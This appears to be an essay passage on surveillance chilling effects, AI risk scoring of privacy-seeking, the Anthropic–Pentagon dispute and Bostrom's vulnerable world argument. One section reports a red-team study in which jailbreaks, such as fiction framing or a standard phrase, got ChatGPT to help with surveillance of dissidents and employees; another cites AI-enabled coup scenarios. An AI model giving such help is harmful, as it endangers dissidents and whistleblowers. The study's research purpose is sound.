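Traffic to the whole site fell by 15 percent that month, which leaves only about 10 percentage points of the drop in the terrorism articles unexplained. When Penney corrected for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next, the drop shrank to 7 percent for the security articles but stayed at about 25 percent for the most sensitive articles.

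The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. With the Hamas article included, the June drop was still large, but the later trend did not change significantly. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, pointed out that Penney had counted only desktop visits while readers were moving to phones. The figure for the whole site included phones, so it is a poor comparison for the later decline. The security and infrastructure articles are a better one if Penney also counted only their desktop visits, and traffic to neither group began to fall after the leaks.

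The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also explain part of the drop. Readers probably looked up terrorism more than usual that spring. If so, some of the fall in June was a return to normal.

Penney argued that fear of prosecution could not fully explain the results, since there was no evidence that anyone had faced charges for reading Wikipedia. But readers may have feared other consequences, such as ending up on a list. Penney also asked 415 online workers whether they would avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, higher than for the other questions but slightly below the middle, which suggests mild reluctance.

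### Speaking while someone may be listening

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff studied what people are willing to say to each other, which page-view counts do not measure. Her experiment had 255 participants, all American internet users. Some first read a reminder that the government may monitor what people do online. All then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. They gave their own opinion, estimated what most Americans thought, and rated how willing they would be to comment on the post or share it.

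The reminder made people who thought the surveillance was justified less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. It did not have this effect on people who thought the surveillance was wrong. This weakens the argument that people with nothing to hide lose nothing, because the people who approved of monitoring were the ones who held back. The finding also fits Penney's account better than Schauer's, since supporters of the program presumably had the least fear of punishment. Marthews and Tucker cite a July 2013 Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data.

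The experiment asked 255 people what they would do about one imaginary post, and that is a small sample to divide by opinion, attitude and whether they received the reminder. It shows that this kind of chill is plausible, but not how often it silences people in ordinary life.

Daragh Murray and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Zimbabwe and Uganda, including activists, journalists and lawyers, about the effects of surveillance. Interviewees described censoring themselves and avoiding colleagues whom they believed the state was watching. They found it harder to trust each other, and opposition movements depend on trust. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the study does not show how common these effects are in either country. Both governments have also jailed opponents, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of surveillance from the fear of arrest.

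American courts have long recognized the danger to association. *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, traces a line of Supreme Court cases on forced disclosure. In 1958, the Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list. In 2021, it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors, although the state kept the names secret and the federal tax authorities already had them. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had required no proof that donors were staying away.

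The membership of a private group chat is a modern version of such a list. The article criticizes the Court as inconsistent because it accepted the risk of a chilling effect in these cases but turned away people who said surveillance had chilled them, on the grounds that they had no concrete injury.

Surveillance also affects everyday dealings with institutions. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne found in American survey data that people who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were less likely than similar people without such contact to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in volunteer or religious groups, which mostly do not keep records. People who merely disliked institutions would probably have avoided both kinds.

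Brayne's finding supports the feedback loop that Joh's work suggests, in which police attention leads people to avoid being recorded. An agency that treated the resulting gaps in the data as suspicious would be penalizing people for reacting to its own conduct. However, the study cannot rule out other explanations, such as a chaotic home life that leads to both arrests and missed medical care.

### Whether AI changes the effect

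AI could make the chilling effect worse, because software can read every message while human analysts can read only a few. The effect could also be milder if people mind being monitored by a machine less than by a person. In experiments about work and study by Schlund and Zitek (2024), participants who thought an algorithm was monitoring them felt less free, complained more and performed worse than those who thought a person was. This is evidence against a milder effect, but the participants were doing tasks such as brainstorming, which is very different from criticizing a government.

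There appear to be few experiments from 2025 and 2026 on AI surveillance and political speech, so the earlier results have not been well tested with newer systems. The most recent addition is a study by Penney and the law professor Danielle Citron, which Penney told Hendrix had found a chill in Google searches and Wikipedia traffic after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. That agrees with the studies of the Snowden leaks, though fear of prosecution is a more realistic explanation in this case.

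### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of government purchases with news reports of unrest across the country. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because places that buy cameras differ from places that do not. The economists got around this by using the weather, since fine weather brings more people onto the streets and has nothing to do with local politics. They found that fine weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

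Suppose that a dry season normally adds ten protests in a city, but only six in a city with many cameras. The difference of four is an estimate of how many protests the cameras prevented. The estimate is good only if the cities are otherwise alike. A local government that buys cameras might also censor the news more strictly, and then some of the missing protests would have happened without being reported.

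The study cannot show exactly why unrest fell. People may have stayed home because they expected the cameras to identify them, which would be a chilling effect, or police may have used the cameras to find organizers and detain them beforehand. The result also may not apply to democracies, because Chinese protesters risk much harsher punishment than most Western ones, which makes facial recognition more frightening. Xinjiang is the extreme case within China, since people there had reason to fear both having a phone and giving it up.

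### The double bind

People who fear surveillance may speak less freely, but they can partly protect themselves by encrypting their messages, leaving their phones at home or covering their faces. If a system counts these precautions as signs of a threat, it takes away that protection, because trying to speak privately gets a person flagged. Staying silent may also draw suspicion, judging by the instructions given to US visa officers about applicants with no online presence.

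Suppose 1,000 people in a town want to discuss a police shooting. Of these, 700 do so openly and 300 stay silent because they fear monitoring. An encrypted app brings 200 of the 300 into the discussion. Then a newspaper reports that the police flag people who use the app. Of the 200, 120 leave and the other 80 stay and are put on a list. The number of silent people rises from 100 to 220, so the flagging has reversed 60 percent of the increase in participation that the app produced.

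In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks, organized on the messaging app Telegram and bought train tickets with cash so that their travel cards would not record the trip. In October the government banned masks at public gatherings. The protests went on for months, so the ban did not stop determined protesters as the government wanted, but nobody knows how many cautious people stayed home.

No study described here directly measured this second chill, and there does not appear to be one that has. The research on the first chill covers what people do when they think someone is watching, but not what they do when the means of avoiding the watcher is also treated as suspicious.

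Some of the data that seems to show people turning to privacy tools after a surveillance scare is unreliable. Marthews and Tucker note that daily users of Tor rose from under 1 million to more than 5 million in the summer and fall of 2013, then settled at 2 to 3 million. The rise followed Snowden's disclosures, but most of it came from a botnet, a network of infected computers that had started to use Tor. The search engine DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, also grew, but at the end of 2013 it had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic.

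An experiment could test the double bind fairly cheaply. Researchers would divide volunteers at random into four groups and ask each person to comment on a controversial topic:

- The first group hears nothing about monitoring.
- The second learns that the authorities monitor comments.
- The third learns the same, but can comment through a private channel.
- The fourth has the private channel too, and learns that the authorities flag people who use it.

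If the private channel works as a remedy, the third group should speak almost as freely as the first. If flagging cancels that remedy, the fourth group should be as reluctant as the second. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would probably detect a drop from 60 to 50 percent in the share willing to speak.

Secrecy and default encryption limit the double bind in practice. A truly secret rule deters nobody at first. But news of stops and trials gets out, and people who know that some precautions count against them, without knowing which, may give up several. Because of default encryption, the bind is worst for people who need more protection than their phones provide.

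### Protests that went ahead

Many people speak out even though they know someone is watching. Large crowds protested in Minneapolis in early 2026 against the federal immigration operation, and many residents joined Signal chats to follow what agents were doing. This is good evidence that surveillance does not stop a movement when people are angry enough. It is weaker evidence of how many people stayed away, because a march of 10,000 looks the same whether 10,500 people wanted to come or 15,000 did.

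The crowds turned out months before prosecutors announced the Minnesota conspiracy charges in June, so their turnout is not evidence of whether the charges frightened anyone. The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ Is Trying So Hard to Scare People Away* (2026) argued that fear was the purpose. It noted that many earlier federal indictments over protests against mass deportations had fallen apart, and quoted the US attorney as saying that his office wanted "to get the story out". Prosecutors publicize ordinary cases as well, so the remark is weak evidence of a plan to frighten people, and even clear evidence of a plan would not prove that it had worked. Comparing turnout at similar protests before and after June, in Minnesota and in states without such a case, would be a first step toward measuring any effect.

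In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN, 28 percent of the American writers who responded said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. The true share may be lower, because worried writers may have been more likely to respond.

People often say they value their privacy but post personal details anyway, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. If stated worries are a poor guide to behavior, Stoycheff's results may overstate the chilling effect. But the Wikipedia figures record behavior, and they suggest that many readers did avoid articles. Other researchers expect any chilling effect to fade as people get used to surveillance. Penney's data cannot settle that because it ends 14 months after the leaks.

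The evidence supports a moderate chilling effect on the general public, and perhaps a much stronger one on people who have reason to think they are targets. The targeted group matters more for risk scores, but the largest studies count everyone together. If 5 percent of readers gave up a topic completely and the rest did not change, total traffic would fall by only 5 percent.

### Deterrence that protects speech

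The law is meant to deter some conduct. A camera that discourages arson does not chill anyone's rights, nor does an investigation that makes people afraid to plan an ambush. Beraja and colleagues' measure of unrest does not show whether the deterrence they found was of violence or of peaceful protest, because a government can treat a riot and a peaceful march as the same problem.

Surveillance can also help people speak. *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (Citron and Penney, 2019) argues that online abuse drives women and members of marginalized groups off the internet, and that laws against it can bring them back. *Fear and Free Speech* (Norton, 2025) similarly argues that fear of violent speakers silences their targets, just as fear of the government silences some speakers.

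Someone who sends death threats to a school board member may well use an anonymous account and an encrypted app. If the police cannot find the sender, the board member may stop attending public meetings. The police have a strong reason to break through the sender's privacy, and the threat itself gives them grounds for a warrant. Treating use of the app as suspicious would add very little to that evidence, and it might silence other people who use the app because they have received threats themselves.

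## Opposing powerful AI and those who control it

When people oppose powerful AI, the government or company they oppose may also run the system that scores them. Police looking for someone who threatened a school board member usually have no stake in the quarrel, and a border agency gains little from flagging a harmless driver. But an official whose AI program is under attack may gain a good deal from learning who is talking to the press.

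### Which kinds of opposition need privacy

People who want to restrict powerful AI, or hold its owners to account, can talk to reporters, organize, refuse to work on it, sue or vote. Each of these has a public part and a private part.

| Way of opposing | What has to stay private | What happens in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | The source's identity and contact with the reporter | The published story |
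| Meetings | Who came and what they plan, at least at first | The demonstration |
| Organized refusal at work | The first conversations | The petition or strike |
| Lawsuits | Talks with lawyers | Court filings, usually with the plaintiff's name |
| Voting | The ballot | The campaign |

Whistleblowers need privacy the most, because they risk their jobs and sometimes prosecution. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks internally.

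Workers organizing a refusal need privacy mainly at the start, when there are few of them. An employer can dismiss five engineers who sign a petition against a military contract, but it can't easily dismiss 500. Residents who oppose a data center need less privacy, since they can speak at public hearings under their own names.

### Whether scoring weakens opposition

The argument that scoring privacy-seeking protects the people who control AI has four premises:

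1. Some opposition works only if part of it stays private.
2. The people involved take the precautions that scoring systems count as suspicious.
3. Fear of a flag makes some of them give up.
4. Nobody else does what they would have done.

The first premise holds for whistleblowers and the early stages of organizing, but a lot of opposition is public throughout. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a rival company, against the Defense Department, according to the court docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

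The second is largely true. A source who leaves her phone at home, takes back roads to the meeting and writes to the reporter on Signal would match criteria from several of the systems described earlier. But investigators often have better ways to find sources. In 2017, after The Intercept gave the NSA a copy of a secret report it was preparing to publish, investigators found that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. They didn't need a score to identify her, and she would have been harder to find if she had done more to protect her privacy.

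The evidence for the third premise is indirect. Research on chilling effects suggests that people who think they are targets, as an AI company's internal critics might, hold back more than the general public does. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these critics a risk score would deter.

The fourth premise depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose 20 employees know about a dangerous flaw, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 88 percent. If fear of being flagged halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 64 percent. If only three employees know, the same halving lowers it from 27 percent to 14 percent. Scoring therefore causes a larger proportional drop when fewer people know, and AI may reduce the number who know.

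### Surveillance with fewer staff

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 people. Reading people's mail and listening to their calls took a lot of labor.

Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day. If a clerk can read 5,000 messages in a shift, an agency needs 10,000 clerks to read them all. If software reads each message for a hundredth of a cent and passes 1 percent on for checking, the agency needs only 100 clerks and $5,000 a day for the software. Cheap reading also makes privacy-seeking more conspicuous, because encrypted messages are no longer among millions of others that the agency never reads.

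Staff can also refuse orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German security forces, who had prepared to use force, let them pass. Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. They fear that advanced AI will remove this check and let a small group seize power, most likely leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials.

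In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss without a coup. As AI takes over people's work, governments and companies need people less and slowly stop serving them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, officials will still need human staff, who can still refuse to cooperate.

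Human staff are not a dependable check either, as the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets suggest. AI has not replaced everyone yet, since a deputy still had to pull over Alek Schott. So far, AI has mainly changed the analysis stage, where someone decides whom to look at.

### What ChatGPT helped with

Software can refuse too, if its developer trains it to. Hussain (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* by sending 110 requests for help with surveillance to the free public version of ChatGPT between March 2 and May 17, 2026. Half were plain requests, and the rest used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction.

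| Requests | Number | ChatGPT gave substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60%) |
| Jailbreak | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| Total | 110 | 73 (66%) |

Hussain repeated the 22 plain requests that had failed, with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, and eight succeeded. ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, but with only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship. ChatGPT began one answer by declining to help anyone identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a government could identify protest organizers from camera footage, phone records and social media.

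Two of the answers are directly relevant to privacy-seeking. In response to a jailbreak, ChatGPT wrote a program that sorts the websites each device on a network visits into categories, including VPNs. In response to a plain request, it designed a product to estimate how likely each employee was to file a formal complaint, partly from signs that the employee had become isolated in the company's communications. An employee who stopped using the office chat because she was planning to report her employer might well get a high score.

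The percentages do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to see what the chatbot could produce. Some of the requests, such as planning a city's street cameras, also have ordinary uses. Hussain was the only person who judged the answers, although two AI models agreed with 85 to 96 percent of the judgments. The study did not compare the answers with web search results, so it does not show how much ChatGPT adds. ChatGPT probably adds little for a state with skilled engineers and more for a small employer or police department that has none.

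### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had contracts with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

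The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. The administration objected to a technology company controlling what the military may do.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried about legal surveillance. He wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Parnell's assurance did not settle the matter, because a promise to obey the law would not rule out this practice.

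On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The department canceled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to Hussain, OpenAI also relies on contract terms against mass domestic surveillance.

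Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and it got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had punished the company for its criticism. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

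On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

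Lin's ruling remained in effect. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the full court would agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the government since 2018.

The judges disagreed partly about whether the company's refusal was a sign that it might secretly interfere with its own product, as the department claimed. That inference seems weak, since a company planning sabotage would have good reason to sign the contract and say nothing. The majority also accepted the department's better argument, that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations whether or not the company had bad intent.

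Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the public only from surveillance with Claude, since the government can buy AI from another company. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed Lin's decision but argued that people's privacy should not depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. EFF wants Congress to pass privacy laws instead.

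### How AI companies monitor their users

AI companies monitor their users for misuse, which can protect dissidents. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it traced to China. Hussain writes that the account holders had been debugging a tool meant to find human rights demonstrations on social media and report them to the Chinese authorities.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so people there usually need a VPN to reach it. Someone building a monitoring tool and a dissident translating a foreign news article would both have to hide their location, so what they ask the chatbot to do can distinguish them, but their VPN use can't. Because OpenAI has chosen not to serve certain countries, it has a legitimate reason to look for VPNs that wouldn't apply to a police force. But AI companies generally don't publish the signals they use to detect abuse, so users can't tell how much hiding their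 location counts against them.

Companies also have to decide what to do about users who do not identify themselves. OpenAI asks some organizations for a government ID before they can build software with its most advanced models. In September 2025 it announced that when it was unsure of a ChatGPT user's age, it would default to the version for under-18s and let adults prove their age. As with a high default for a blank travel history, the missing information counts against an adult who wants privacy. The harm is much smaller, though, because the adult gets a more restricted chatbot rather than an interrogation.

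Some anonymity remains because ChatGPT works without an account, which is how Hussain ran all the tests. This lets a worried employee ask about whistleblower law without giving her name, but it also lets someone else ask just as easily for help spying on her.

### Critics of AI companies

Companies can also seek their critics' private messages through the courts. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plans to restructure as a for-profit business, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home that demanded his private communications with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had backed Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was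 behind the group.

Unlike someone who is secretly flagged, Calvin knew who wanted the messages and could ask a judge to block the subpoena. The subpoena may still discourage the next former employee from writing to a group like Encode, and it gives such people a good reason to use disappearing messages.

AI companies also face real threats. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. OpenAI needed to act on the reported threat, but it would have learned almost nothing from the fact that activists in such groups often prefer private chats.

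### The safety case for monitoring everyone

The best argument against protecting privacy-seeking comes from people who worry about catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

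In such a world, punishment would not be enough, because some people can't be deterred. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. If each of them could destroy a city, governments would have to stop them all before they act, which would require watching everyone closely.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose.

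Citizens may not take the tag off except where there are enough other sensors, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom doesn't say what happens to someone who breaks this rule. He mentions arrests only of people who refuse to stop a forbidden activity after repeated warnings. An officer could not easily warn someone who had left the tag in a drawer, so the authorities would presumably have to send someone in person.

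Suppose a country of 100 million people requires everyone to wear a monitoring tag, and 100 of them are would-be mass killers. In one week, ten of the would-be killers remove their tags, and one in every 10,000 other people removes a tag or has one break. Officers who responded to every alert would visit about 10,000 harmless people to find ten who might each destroy a city, and most people would probably think that worth doing. Suspecting someone for removing a tag is also fairer than suspecting them for taking a back road or using an encrypted chat, because everyone knows that the law requires the tag. But removing it is informative largely because the law has stopped most harmless people from doing so.

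Bostrom also imagines a milder version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. Someone would have to decide who goes on the list, and would be tempted to use a risk score.

### Replies to the safety case

Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build the tag. He says the case for such surveillance is only as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable, and he declines to judge whether that case outweighs the dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

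Even someone who accepts the hypothesis has little reason to score privacy-seeking. In the same country of 100 million, suppose that 90 of the 100 killers and 5 percent of everyone else use a private messenger. A system that flags its users would flag about 5 million harmless people and miss ten killers, who could still destroy ten cities. Bostrom similarly argues that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how few of them it would take to cause a catastrophe. His argument needs near-perfect prevention, so it supports watching everyone or controlling the dangerous materials, not a score that catches only most offenders.

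The people in charge of the monitoring may also be dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that monitoring could help despots survive a rebellion, and that even a system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Davidson and colleagues' view strengthens this worry, because they think heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. A government that could watch everyone could much more easily stop opponents from organizing.

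Bostrom suggests a monitoring system that can operate only with permission from several independent parties and that shows each official only what they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a government from rushing out a worse one after an attack. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on the parties staying independent, and a government that has already seized power could replace them.

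Governments can start with the narrower measures Bostrom lists, such as tracking dangerous materials, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and screening laboratory staff. These measures target people who acquire the means to cause a catastrophe, so they don't affect most privacy-seeking. He also proposes better systems for whistleblowers, who would need a way to report unobserved. A monitoring station worker who wanted to report an abuse there would have to do so while wearing a surveillance tag.
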